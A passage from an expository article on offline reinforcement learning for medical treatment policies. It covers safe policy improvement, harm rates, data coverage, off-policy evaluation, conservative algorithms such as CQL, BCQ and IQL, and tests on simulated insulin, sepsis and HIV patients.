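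*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate statistical test in each state to decide whether to depart from what most clinicians did. In the dose example, if every success rate is equally likely beforehand, C is the leading candidate, but the probability that it is no better than A is about 26%. A hospital that tolerates only a 5% risk of that would keep A.

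Sonabend-W and colleagues argue that this approach adapts to the state of medical knowledge. If nearly all doctors follow a guideline, the records contain few alternatives and the learner sticks to the guideline. If doctors disagree, the records contain more alternatives and the learner departs from the majority more often. This works well when the guideline is good, as they assume in their example. But doctors can also agree on an outdated guideline, and then the records lack the evidence that would show it is outdated.

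One remedy is to set a higher minimum, since the lower-bound method accepts any value. A hospital whose protocol succeeds in 70% of patients could require 80% if trials elsewhere had shown that a newer protocol achieved it. The algorithm would then return "No Solution Found" more often, particularly if the hospital's records contained few of the newer treatments.

The standard can also go out of date between when the records are collected and when the learned policy is used. Suppose the records come from the protocol with a 70% success rate, and the hospital has since adopted the one with 80%. A learned policy with a 75% success rate would improve on the policy in the data, but replacing the current protocol with it would cause five additional failures per 100 patients.

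Small permitted losses can also add up. If a hospital updates its policy five times and compares each version only with the one before, a ζ of 0.01 allows a total loss of 0.05. Comparing every version with the original policy would prevent this, but each update would still have its own chance of failure.

### Average benefit and individual harm

V is an average, so a new policy can meet the guarantee while making some patients worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example of four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Choosing surgery every time produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in four of the eight decisions the patient would have done better on medication. Choosing surgery first and medication second lowers the total to 29 and the number of harmful decisions to two.

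They define the *harm rate* as the probability that a patient's outcome is worse under the chosen action than it would have been under a reference action:

Harm rate = P[Y(chosen) < Y(reference), given the patient's state]

The method reduces each recorded outcome Y by a penalty proportional to the harm rate, then learns a policy from the adjusted outcomes.

The harm rate is hard to estimate because no patient receives both treatments. Suppose the success rates of 80% for A and 84.4% for B were exactly right. B might help everyone whom A would help, and some others too, in which case switching harms nobody. Or A might have worked for every patient for whom B fails, in which case switching harms 15.6% of patients. The records fit both possibilities equally well, and no amount of additional data of the same kind could distinguish them. Li and colleagues assume a value for the correlation between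 a patient's two possible outcomes and check how the results change with other values.

They tested the method on HIV treatment with data for 8,916 synthetic patients, though they describe this as a real-world application. A learner that ignored harm reached an estimated outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 27%. With a moderate penalty and an assumed correlation of zero, the outcome was 5.11 and the harm rate 8%. The policy in the data did worst on both measures, at 3.35 and 38%.

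Any safe-improvement test based on averages would rank the learner that ignored harm higher, even though its treatment was worse than the reference for about a quarter of patients. However, the reference was one fixed drug combination, not the treatment each patient would have received under the old policy, so the figures do not show how many patients would be worse off under the new policy.

A hospital can get some protection by applying the guarantee separately to groups it has reason to worry about, such as patients with kidney failure, but each count is then based on fewer patients. If five of the 45 patients who received B had kidney failure, SPIBB with N at 30 would leave B at its old frequency for that group. This protects them from a poorly tested change, but they miss out on the improvement if B is better.

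### What the theorems assume about the records

The probability δ accounts for bad luck in which patients entered the records and how they fared, but not for records that describe the wrong thing. A larger dataset does not fix that problem.

The theorems treat all patients in the same recorded state as interchangeable. If clinicians gave B to patients who looked healthier in ways nobody recorded, SPIBB would attribute the difference in outcomes to the dose. One patient can also account for several decisions. If the 45 uses of B came from only three people, they would provide much less evidence about how B works in others, but SPIBB would still count all 45.

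Defining a state is difficult. With up to 140 features per patient, as in Insulin4RL, hardly any two patients match exactly, so almost every count would be one. Researchers can sort patients into broader groups, which raises the counts but mixes people who may respond differently. They can also count similar cases as partial matches. Laroche and colleagues did this in a simulated helicopter task, where SPIBB improved on the old policy while a standard deep-learning method did much worse than the old policy. Their proof of safe improvement, however, covers only problems with a finite number of states and exact counts.

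The recorded actions must also match the treatments patients received. If the records show doctors' orders that nurses sometimes corrected, copying the old policy is no longer a safe fallback, because the copy would reproduce the orders without the corrections.

Finally, the guarantees assume that future patients will respond as past ones did. Thomas and colleagues warn that theirs are only approximate if this assumption fails, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because users change. Hospitals change too. For example, if doctors begin prescribing steroids to more patients but the records omit this, an insulin dose that used to work for 84% of patients may no longer be enough.

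## When the learner proposes a treatment the old policy never gave

Safe policy improvement methods such as SPIBB keep to the old policy wherever the records contain too few examples of an alternative. Many other learners have no such rule and can recommend a treatment that no clinician gave to a similar patient. The records then don't show how such patients would have done on the recommended treatment.

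Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 decisions about patients whose glucose is steady at 190, and that the average returns below are accurate.

| Change in insulin infusion | Decisions | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 10 |
| Up 1 unit an hour | 300 | 14 |
| Up 2 units an hour | 100 | 18 |
| Up 5 units an hour | 0 | Unknown |

Raising the infusion by 2 units worked best of the options clinicians tried. A straight line through the three averages predicts a return of 30 for a rise of 5 units, and nothing in the records contradicts that prediction, but such a rise could push glucose dangerously low.

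### Coverage

*Coverage* is the degree to which the data contain the actions that a new policy would take in the same states. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) discusses it as the ratio of how often a combination of state and action would occur under the new policy to how often it occurs in the data. In the example, if a new policy always raised the infusion by 2 units, the ratio would be 10, so each recorded case would have to represent ten future ones. For a rise of 5 units, the ratio would be infinite because the data contain no such cases.

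The ratio depends on states as well as actions, because a new policy can bring patients into conditions that used to be rare. For example, a policy that gives more insulin will produce more patients with a glucose of 75, and the data need to include enough such patients for the learner to learn how to treat them.

Many proofs about offline learning assume that the ratio stays below a fixed limit for every possible policy. Liu and colleagues call this unrealistic in healthcare, where decisions with a poor prognosis may be very rare or absent. Their method only needs the data to cover a good policy. For example, a learner can choose between two sensible insulin doses without records of absurd ones, as long as it can identify which doses the records cover.

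### A protocol that nobody breaks

Coverage is worst when a hospital follows a written rule without exception. Suppose every nurse starts insulin at 2 units an hour once glucose passes 180, and never before. The records then contain no untreated patient at 220 and no treated patient at 150.

If glucose falls from 220 to 190 after an insulin infusion starts, the insulin may have caused the fall, or glucose that high may tend to fall by itself. A researcher cannot tell which without untreated patients at 220 for comparison.

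Patients near the threshold are an exception. Patients at 182 get insulin and those at 178 don't, although a small measurement error could have put any of them on the other side. If the two groups do differently afterwards, insulin is the likely reason. But this comparison only covers a dose of 2 units at a glucose of about 180, so it might support moving the threshold to 175 but not to 140. Many patients at 178 will also pass 180 at the next reading, so the comparison is partly between starting insulin now and an hour later. And if nurses repeat a reading of 182 hoping to avoid an infusion, the groups are no longer alike.

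Departures from the protocol also provide comparisons. If staff break protocol in 2% of 10,000 decisions, the data include 200 departures, an average of about 13 for each of the other 15 options in Insulin4RL. Like the Boston clinicians' arbitrary preferences, these departures are most useful when they have nothing to do with the patient, such as when the pharmacy runs out of insulin.

### How a gap in the data becomes a recommendation

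Q-learning handles actions missing from the data badly because it updates its estimates using the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whether or not anyone took that action there. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*, in which the learner assigns an unrealistic value to a combination of state and action that the data do not contain.

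These errors need not make the estimates too high on average, but taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. If all 16 insulin options were equally good, and each estimate were off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 8.8 points too high on average. This error carries back into the estimates for earlier decisions. If each of 12 decisions adds the same amount, without discounting, the estimate for the first decision is about 106 points too high.

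Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated hopping robot. One program chose the robot's actions and learned from the results, while a second used the same algorithm and data but had no control over the actions. The second did much worse in every trial. In another test, the learner received a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. The expert's records contained few bad actions, so the learner had little evidence that the alternatives were bad.

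Riachi and colleagues describe a learned policy for sepsis that recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severely ill patients. The reward penalised high organ-failure scores, which these patients tended to have even when doctors treated them aggressively. The learner therefore associated aggressive treatment with low rewards. The records did not include similar patients who went untreated, so it had no way to learn that withholding treatment might be worse.

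### How few records count in an evaluation

Poor coverage also makes it hard to check a policy before using it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from data produced by a different policy. Importance sampling, which Thomas and colleagues used in their safety test, gives each patient's record a weight:

weight = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / μ(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, and μ is the probability that clinicians would take it. The method multiplies each patient's return by the weight and averages the results.

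A deterministic policy gives every action a probability of 0 or 1, so a single disagreement with the clinician reduces a patient's weight to zero. If the policy agrees with clinicians half the time, independently at each of 12 decisions, only about one patient in 4,096 (2¹²) keeps a nonzero weight. In a dataset of 10,000 patients, that leaves about 2. With 90% agreement at each decision, about 2,800 would remain.

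Each of the remaining records has a weight of 4,096. If two patients remain and both lived, the estimated survival rate is 2 × 4,096 / 10,000, or 82%. If only one of them lived, it is 41%. If three remain and all lived, it is 123%. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the total number of patients, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. This introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on the outcomes of only two or three patients.

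The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one patient supplies half the total weight.

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, calculated the effective sample size for four reinforcement learning policies for sepsis. Although there were 2,297 test patients, the policies' average effective sample sizes ranged from only 1.7 to 19.3. A policy that chose treatments at random received the highest estimated value, 97.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, with an effective sample size of 1.6. Policies that depart further from what clinicians do are harder to check because fewer records remain to test them.

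The weights also depend on μ, which researchers usually have to estimate. If a model underestimates each of 12 probabilities by 10%, the weight is about 3.5 times too large. Nambiar and colleagues avoided weights of zero by assuming the new policy would choose other actions with a small probability. This keeps more records, but the estimate is then for a policy that sometimes picks a treatment at random.

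A learner that searches for the policy with the highest estimate can exploit these gaps, as Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) show in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*. Suppose clinicians treat 100 patients with mild illness, of whom 95 survive, and 100 with severe illness, of whom 50 survive. A policy could copy the clinicians for the mild cases and choose a treatment nobody has tried for the severe ones. The severe cases then get a weight of zero, so weighted importance sampling averages only the mild cases and estimates a survival rate of 95%, compared with the clinicians' 72.5%.

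Testing the policy on separate records doesn't expose the problem, because the severe cases drop out of those too. Ordinary importance sampling doesn't reward this avoidance when no return is negative, because the missing patients then count as zeros. The paper's remedy is to allow only actions that clinicians took for patients in similar states.

### Evaluation with a fitted model

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids multiplying probabilities. It fits a model of Q values, which are the expected long-run returns from taking an action in a given state and then following the new policy. It starts with a rough guess at these values. For each recorded decision, it adds the reward to the discounted Q value of the action the *new policy* would take in the next state. It refits the model to these totals and repeats until the values settle. The policy's estimated value is the average Q value of its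 first action across all patients.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can use every decision, even if the patient's treatment as a whole never matched the new policy. With 10,000 patients and 12 decisions each, it uses 120,000 decisions, whereas importance sampling would leave only two patients to use. In effect, FQE joins the early treatment of one patient to the later treatment of another.

Like the theorems on safe policy improvement, this approach treats patients in the same recorded state as interchangeable. That is wrong if only one of them has failing kidneys and the records omit it. The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true values, and it must extrapolate correctly to any of the new policy's actions that the data don't cover.

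FQE gives no automatic warning when the data don't cover a proposed treatment. Importance sampling would have no matching records for the 5-unit rise, but a straight-line model in FQE would return a value of 30. FQE takes no maximum over actions, so it avoids one source of overestimation. But a learner may have chosen the policy because it overrated an unseen action, and an FQE model that extrapolates the same way will repeat the mistake.

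Riachi and colleagues describe these methods as biased but less erratic than importance sampling. *Doubly robust* estimators combine the two approaches, using weighted records to correct the model's errors. The correction depends on records that match the new policy, so it is also unreliable when the effective sample size is small.

### Allowing only familiar treatments

One way to deal with actions missing from the data is to forbid them. Fujimoto and colleagues did this in batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains one model to imitate the actions in the data and another to estimate their values. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) adapted BCQ to problems with a fixed list of options. This version divides each action's estimated probability by that of the most common action in the same state, and discards any action whose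 ratio falls below a threshold.

In the insulin example, a threshold of 0.3 limits BCQ to options that clinicians chose at least 180 times. BCQ can then leave the infusion alone or raise it by 1 unit, and it picks the 1-unit rise. A threshold of 0.05 also allows the 2-unit rise, which has the highest return. At 0, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning and may choose the 5-unit rise, while at 1 it imitates the clinicians. BCQ applies the same restriction when it updates its estimates, so unseen actions cannot inflate the values of earlier decisions.

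This makes BCQ much safer than ordinary Q-learning when the data are narrow. On simulated robots, it matched or beat the policy that produced the data in every task, including one where that policy acted at random 30% of the time. On Atari video games, most algorithms tested did worse than the partly trained program that supplied the data. BCQ did at least as well as that program did without its random actions, but the paper reporting this describes the result as close to robust imitation. The proof that BCQ does at least as well as the old policy applies only when an action always has the same effect in a given state, which is not true of patients.

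BCQ cannot find improvements that depend on a rare treatment, even one with plenty of evidence. If a hospital has a million records of similar patients, a treatment that 1% of them received has 10,000 cases, but it would still fail a threshold of 0.3. In a rare state, however, a treatment can pass with very little evidence. If there are only three similar patients and two received the same drug, that drug passes easily.

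In their work on coverage, Liu and colleagues apply the limit to how often a state and action occur together. Their method gives any combination below the limit a value of zero, the lowest possible return in their setting. The insulin reward can be negative, so a hospital using it would need a lower value. In small test problems, BCQ and SPIBB (using an estimated old policy) found the best policy less often for a while as the data grew, because they relied on rare events that had begun to appear. Their method avoided this, but like BCQ it cannot recommend a treatment that lacks data.

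### Lowering the value of unfamiliar treatments

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but makes poorly supported ones look worse. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error:

α × [average Q of the actions the learner favours − average Q of the actions in the data]

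Training minimises the total, which lowers the values of actions the learner favours and raises those of recorded actions. Levine and colleagues explain that the prediction error limits how far the values of recorded actions can shift, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of actions outside the data.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of a policy is very probably no higher than its true value. The result applies to the policy's average value in a state, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. The proof also assumes that the old policy had some chance of choosing every action, which isn't true of a strictly followed protocol.

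This caution can change which treatment looks best. Ignoring later decisions and sampling error, the formula underestimates the value of a policy that always takes one action by α(1/p − 1), where p is the share of clinicians' decisions that used that action. In the insulin example, with α at 1, the values of leaving the infusion alone, raising it by 1 unit and raising it by 2 units fall from 10, 14 and 18 to 9.3, 11.7 and 9, so the 1-unit rise looks best. With α at 0.1, the 2-unit rise looks best, and with α at 5, leaving the infusion alone does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as a common range for α, but the right value depends on the scale of the rewards, and some versions of the method adjust it automatically.

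With α fixed, the reduction depends on how common a treatment was, not on how many patients received it. This can hurt performance when good actions are a small part of the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on simulated walking robots, using data that mixed expert and random behaviour, and found that it did worse as the random share increased.

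Nambiar and colleagues compared CQL with an ordinary deep Q-learning algorithm on 1.3 million clinic visits by people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. CQL's recommendation matched the clinician's treatment in 62.5% of visits, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary algorithm. The researchers also checked whether the algorithms followed four safety rules, such as not starting metformin in patients with very poor kidney function. CQL followed each rule in at least 98.7% of the relevant visits, while the ordinary algorithm did so in 88.1% to 94.3%, depending on the rule.

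Clinicians left treatment unchanged in about half of the visits where HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, was above target. They intensified treatment in 40% of such visits, and CQL recommended doing so in 38%. When Nambiar and colleagues removed some of the most common decisions from the training data, CQL's figure rose to 74%, while its agreement with clinicians fell to 44%. Its violations of the rule against starting sulphonylureas, a class of diabetes drug, in patients over 70 also rose, from 1.3% to 4.6% of relevant visits. A hospital can block known violations by removing forbidden treatments from the policy's options, but this only works for dangers covered by a written rule.

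### Learning values only from treatments given

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2022, avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions during training. It replaces the maximum over all actions in the next state with a value V fitted only to the actions in the data.

An ordinary fit would set V to their average, which is 12 in the insulin example. IQL penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If underestimates count nine times as much, V rises to 14.7. Increasing that ratio moves V towards 18, the value of the best recorded option, but never past it to the 30 that the straight line predicted. IQL then produces a policy by behaviour cloning, giving more weight to recorded actions whose value exceeds V.

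This prevents imagined returns from spreading through the estimates, but it also limits how much a rare good treatment can contribute. If clinicians had raised the infusion by 2 units in only 1% of cases and left it alone in the other 9%, V would be 13.3 instead of 14.7. A treatment with no records contributes nothing. IQL can also overrate a treatment because of lucky outcomes, as the learner that picked dose C did.

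When doses vary continuously, the final cloning step can itself produce a dose that no clinician gave. If some clinicians gave no insulin and others gave 4 units, a simple model may average the two and output 2 units.

### Keeping patients in familiar states

A series of familiar actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state. Suppose clinicians often raise an infusion by 1 unit but stop after two or three increases. A policy that makes the same increase every hour for ten hours would reach a rate that no patient in the data received. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may reach such states in use even though CQL's training never involves them.

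Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, draw a boundary around the combinations of patient state and treatment in the data. They fit a model of how patients respond, use it to simulate treatment, and search for policies that rarely cross the boundary. Because a common treatment can still be harmful, they also set limits on low oxygen saturation and low urine output.

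They tested the method on records of 18,923 intensive care stays for sepsis. Without the boundary, the policy learned from the simulated patients almost never agreed with the clinicians, and its average estimated return was 8, compared with 73 for the clinicians. With the boundary, it agreed with the clinicians 55% of the time, and its average estimated return was 111.

Estimated mortality was 1.4% under this policy and 6.3% under the clinicians, but no patient received the policy's treatment. A 78% reduction in mortality from adjusting only fluids and blood-pressure drugs would be extraordinary, so an error in the estimate seems more likely than a benefit of that size. Staying close to familiar states can rule out better treatments as well as worse ones. Adding the boundary to CQL raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but also raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%.

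The method is proven to produce a policy that is safe and close to the best one the data support, but the guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. With 13 patient measurements and two drugs, one term in the error bound is divided by the number of records times the 28th power of the model's smoothing distance. If that distance is 0.5, keeping the term below 1 with 95% confidence takes about 800 million records, while the sepsis data contain at most about 340,000 decisions.

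### Recommending what most clinicians do

Matsson and colleagues suggest a simpler approach. They use a decision tree to group patients whom clinicians treat similarly, then recommend the most common treatment in each group. A clinician can read the tree and see why it recommends a treatment. The policy also removes the variation between clinicians that ordinary behaviour cloning can reproduce.

It also leaves more data for evaluation. Among patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the effective sample size was 406, compared with 3 to 7 for the reinforcement learning policies. Estimated disease activity was about 1.8 points lower per treatment stage under the policy than under current practice, on an index where 10 separates low from moderate activity. In sepsis, the policy's effective sample size was 64, and its estimated value of 74 was barely above the clinicians' 72. Half of the estimates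 from repeated splits of the data fell between 67 and 83, so the difference could easily be chance.

Following the majority of clinicians can improve care if the others depart from it mostly out of habit or by mistake. If they depart from it because of something missing from the records, such as a patient's frailty, the policy would withhold a treatment those patients needed, and the evaluation could miss the harm.

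Matsson and colleagues also tried choosing whichever of the three most common treatments had the best average outcome. The estimated benefit in arthritis grew, but the effective sample size fell from 406 to 17. In the insulin example, the method without that step would leave the infusion unchanged, even though that option has the lowest return of the three clinicians tried.

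## Experiments on simulated patients

Hospital records rarely contain enough matching cases to evaluate a policy that departs from clinicians' habits. With a simulator, researchers can test such a policy directly on virtual patients. They can also compare a learner that explores by trial and error with one trained only on past treatment, and count the injuries each causes.

### How the simulators work

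A patient simulator is a program that calculates how a patient's condition changes after each treatment. UVA/Padova, the simulator researchers use most for insulin, uses equations to model how people with type 1 diabetes respond to meals and insulin. According to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal testing in developing insulin controllers. Animal tests come before trials in people, so success in the simulator can justify a human trial but can't replace one. *GUIDE* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning work on glucose control relies on UVA/Padova for both development and testing. An error in its equations could therefore affect many results.

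Other simulators are built from patient records. Xu and colleagues used a sepsis model that sorts patients into 750 states and allows 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The chance of moving from one state to another depends on how often that move occurred in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Their HIV model instead tracks six measurements of a virtual patient's response to two types of drug.

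In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) started with simple equations for how the body responds to treatment, then trained a neural network on one patient's record to correct the equations. They repeated this for 770 people with sepsis to create 770 virtual patients. In *ALPACA*, Brady and Yeh (2026) built a simulator of Alzheimer's disease from 12,984 visits by 1,905 people. Their neural network predicts a patient's condition at the next visit from any combination of 17 classes of medication.

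### Learning from an insulin controller

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, studied a device that automatically adjusts a patient's background insulin. A sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Many commercial devices use a PID controller, a formula that sets the dose according to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

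A PID controller, tuned separately for each of UVA/Padova's 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults), generated 208 days of recorded decisions per patient. Three offline algorithms, BCQ, CQL and TD3-BC, trained on those records. TD3-BC favors doses with a high estimated value but penalizes departures from the recorded ones. A fourth algorithm learned online, by trial and error. Each policy then controlled the pump in ten-day test runs.

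| Policy | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Online learner | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC kept glucose in the healthy range for an extra 53 minutes a day compared with the controller that supplied its data, without increasing the time below 70. BCQ gained slightly more time in range but increased the time below 70 from about 6 minutes a day to 14. CQL spent less time in range than the controller did. Offline learning didn't guarantee an improvement, even with ample data from a well-tuned controller.

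Part of TD3-BC's advantage may come from better information. It received an estimate of the carbohydrate the patient had recently eaten, while the PID controller used only glucose. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that this gave TD3-BC early warning of a rise in glucose. Giving the PID controller the same estimate would have been a fairer test of the learning itself.

A run counted as a failure only if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. Glucose below 40 is life-threatening, so a run could include a dangerous episode without counting as a failure. The tests were also too short to reliably catch rare failures. With three training runs per patient and three tests of each, TD3-BC controlled insulin for about 7.4 years in total. If a policy averaged one failure every 20 years, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none in that time.

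The online learner failed only after training, when it was supposed to be ready for use. Emerson and colleagues tested its final version, whereas earlier studies had picked the version that performed best during training. In one of those studies, almost half the test runs failed when the final version was used instead. Picking the best version would have made the online learner look better, but with real patients it would mean trying every version, including the dangerous ones.

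Producing the offline learners' data required experiments on the virtual patients, though the learners needed no further ones. To tune the PID controller, the researchers tried different settings on each patient for ten days at a time and ranked the results. They later used the 20th-best setting, so they must have tried at least 20, which would take 200 days or more on a real person. They also added random noise to the controller's doses to make the data more varied. This is a mild form of exploration, and none of their six follow-up experiments tested how well the learners would have done without it.

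Their follow-up with worse settings shows how much the result depends on the controller. When TD3-BC learned from the 20th-best setting, its time in range was 3.9 percentage points higher than that controller's, and its time below 70 was 4.7 points lower. But compared with TD3-BC trained on the best setting, its time in range was 13.2 points lower and its time below 70 was 8.1 points higher. This implies that the simulated patients spent roughly 8% of the day below 70, twice the recommended maximum of 4%.

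TD3-BC did worse than the controller when it trained on three weeks of records, but better when it trained on about 100 days. Even then, it used far less data than two online systems in earlier studies, which trained on 1,530 and 7,000 days of simulated data.

A third option is to explore in a simulator and then use the resulting policy on patients. Emerson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on one virtual adult in which a learner that had explored in an imperfect simulator did better than two offline learners.

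*Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, a later paper, also trains its controller offline but adds labels for patients' preferences to the data, so the controller learns from feedback as well as past doses. Its experiments simulated both the patients, again using UVA/Padova, and their feedback, so the results are not an independent check on whether the earlier gains would appear in real people.

### Learning from a policy that had already explored

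A PID controller is a simple formula, so a learner has room to improve on it. *MedGym* presents a harder test because its data come from a policy that reinforcement learning had already optimised for each virtual patient.

That policy was trained to reduce organ failure while staying within limits on vasopressor dose, blood oxygen and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. It learned by trial and error over 200,000 decisions, equivalent to 10,000 four-day courses of treatment with 20 decisions each. Wang and colleagues measured the safety of the finished policies, but not the harm that this trial and error would have done to real patients.

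They then recorded five courses of treatment per patient, adding small random changes to the doses for variety. They trained three offline algorithms on these records: ordinary deep Q-learning, CQL and guarded CQL. Guarded CQL adds a penalty for combinations of state and treatment far from the centre of the data. This penalty is a simplified form of Yan and colleagues' boundary.

The researchers tested each algorithm on ten virtual patients. Each algorithm learned either from five treatment courses of the test patient or from the courses of 100 other patients. The organ-failure score below is the average at the end of treatment, and lower is better. Lactate below 4 mmol/L counts as safe.

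| Learner | Own data: organ failure | Own data: time with safe lactate | Others' data: organ failure | Others' data: time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded CQL | 5.8 | 99.9% | 7.1 | 89.6% |
| CQL | 6.6 | 99.0% | 7.0 | 84.1% |
| Deep Q-learning | 7.8 | 83.7% | 9.3 | 78.8% |

None of the offline learners matched the policy that supplied the data, which scored 5.2 and kept lactate safe 100% of the time. The comparison favours that policy because it had trained over 200,000 decisions, while each learner given the patient's own data had about 100 to learn from. The policy was also already good, so the learners had little room to improve on it.

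The columns for other patients' data are closer to what a hospital would face, since a new patient arrives without a record of several complete courses of treatment. In these columns, deep Q-learning kept lactate safe 78.8% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across the ten patients. That is about the spread one would see if lactate were nearly always safe in eight patients and almost never safe in two. The policy that supplied the data kept lactate safe in all ten, so any patients for whom deep Q-learning failed were treatable.

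Data from more patients is more varied, but much of the variety comes from differences between individuals. A dose that suited one patient may be wrong for another whose records look the same. Wang and colleagues also tried training on ten patients who responded to treatment similarly to the test patient. With this data, deep Q-learning's final score improved from 9.3 to 7.7 (lower is better), but CQL's worsened from 7.0 to 7.6.

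The researchers measured the distance from each learner's decisions to the nearest recorded ones, which helps explain the ranking. Deep Q-learning's decisions were furthest from the data and often involved poorly covered combinations of state and treatment. CQL's decisions were closer and guarded CQL's closer still, which is the pattern that extrapolation error would produce.

In a second set of 15 patients, the policy that supplied the data did worse than in the first, with a final score of 6.9 and safe lactate 92% of the time. All three learners also did worse, and again none beat the policy. But the experiments didn't deliberately vary the policy's quality, and these patients may have been harder to treat, so the result is only weak evidence that a poorer policy produces poorer learners.

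On one measure in a different illness, guarded CQL did outperform the policy that supplied its data. Wang and colleagues built virtual patients with dangerously low blood pressure from synthetic intensive care records. Blood pressure stayed above the minimum 86% of the time under guarded CQL and 78% under the policy that supplied the data. With only ten patients and standard deviations of 20 and 27 points, chance could explain the difference. A policy that had explored and could also choose when to make its next decision did better than both, at 96%.

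### Exploring within a limit for each patient

Xu and colleagues tested whether a learner can keep exploring without much harm to any one patient. Their algorithm gives each patient a separate exploration budget. They ran it on 50,000 virtual patients with sepsis, one after another, and compared it with an algorithm that explored without limits and an earlier conservative one that limits only the total loss across patients.

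The new algorithm stayed within the limit for most patients in at least four repetitions at each budget. The other two exceeded it significantly more often, even when the budget was fairly large. All three approached the best policy at similar rates. The earlier conservative algorithm's violations support the argument that a limit on total loss does not protect individual patients.

In this experiment, a violation means that the expected reward of a patient's treatment fell short of a baseline policy's by more than the budget. Xu and colleagues describe each violation as a failed treatment or an adverse outcome, but a patient could survive a reckless dose, which would count as a violation, or die after treatment that followed the baseline exactly, which would not. The number of violations therefore measures how much risk the learner took, and deaths would have to be counted separately.

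The protection also depends on the baseline. In the sepsis test, the algorithm built its first baseline from 500 randomly generated courses of treatment, each with up to 20 decisions. That is at most 10,000 decisions, or about one for every two of the 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. A learner that stays close to a baseline based on so little data could still treat the first patients badly.

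The HIV experiment shows that the extra exploration may gain little. Each algorithm started with 10,000 randomly collected samples and then treated 1,000 virtual patients for 1,000 days each. Every five days, it chose whether to give a patient both drugs, either one alone, or neither. CQL supplied the baseline policy, so by definition it never broke the limit.

CQL's best return was 3.75 million points. The new algorithm reached 3.84 million with a budget of 40, 3.72 million with 60 and 3.78 million with 100. Ordinary Q-learning, which sometimes chose treatments at random, reached 3.82 million but broke the limit far more often. The best of these results is only 2.4% above CQL's, and a larger budget didn't reliably produce a better policy. These figures are the highest return each algorithm achieved at any point, so they are a poor measure of how the average patient fared along the way.

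The random samples gave CQL more varied starting data than any hospital's records would. If the records had come from a single fixed protocol, exploration could have helped much more. The results therefore apply best where the records already contain a wide range of treatments.

### Virtual patients obey the model

In most of these experiments, the same simulator produced the training data and tested the result, so a policy that exploits an error in the simulator will score well. In *MedGym*'s sepsis equations, for instance, giving fluid raises blood oxygen and urine output and lowers lactate, but no term represents the harm of giving too much, which in real patients can collect in the lungs. The neural network can correct the equations, but it would have to learn about that harm from records of patients who received too much fluid.

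Checking a simulator against more hospital records doesn't fully solve this. The records only show what happened after the treatment a patient received, so they can't confirm predictions about other treatments. Wang and colleagues point out that another set of hospital records would have the same gap, and they warn against treating *MedGym* as a validated copy of real patients.

The same limitation applies to *ALPACA*. Brady and Yeh gave their simulator the medications that patients had actually taken and found no statistically significant difference between the predicted and actual changes from visit to visit. They also report that learned policies achieved better memory scores in the simulator than a model trained to copy clinicians. But those policies chose other medications, which the test didn't cover. If doctors tended to prescribe a drug to people whose memory was already failing fast,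 the simulator could wrongly predict that the drug speeds up the decline, and a policy would learn to avoid it.

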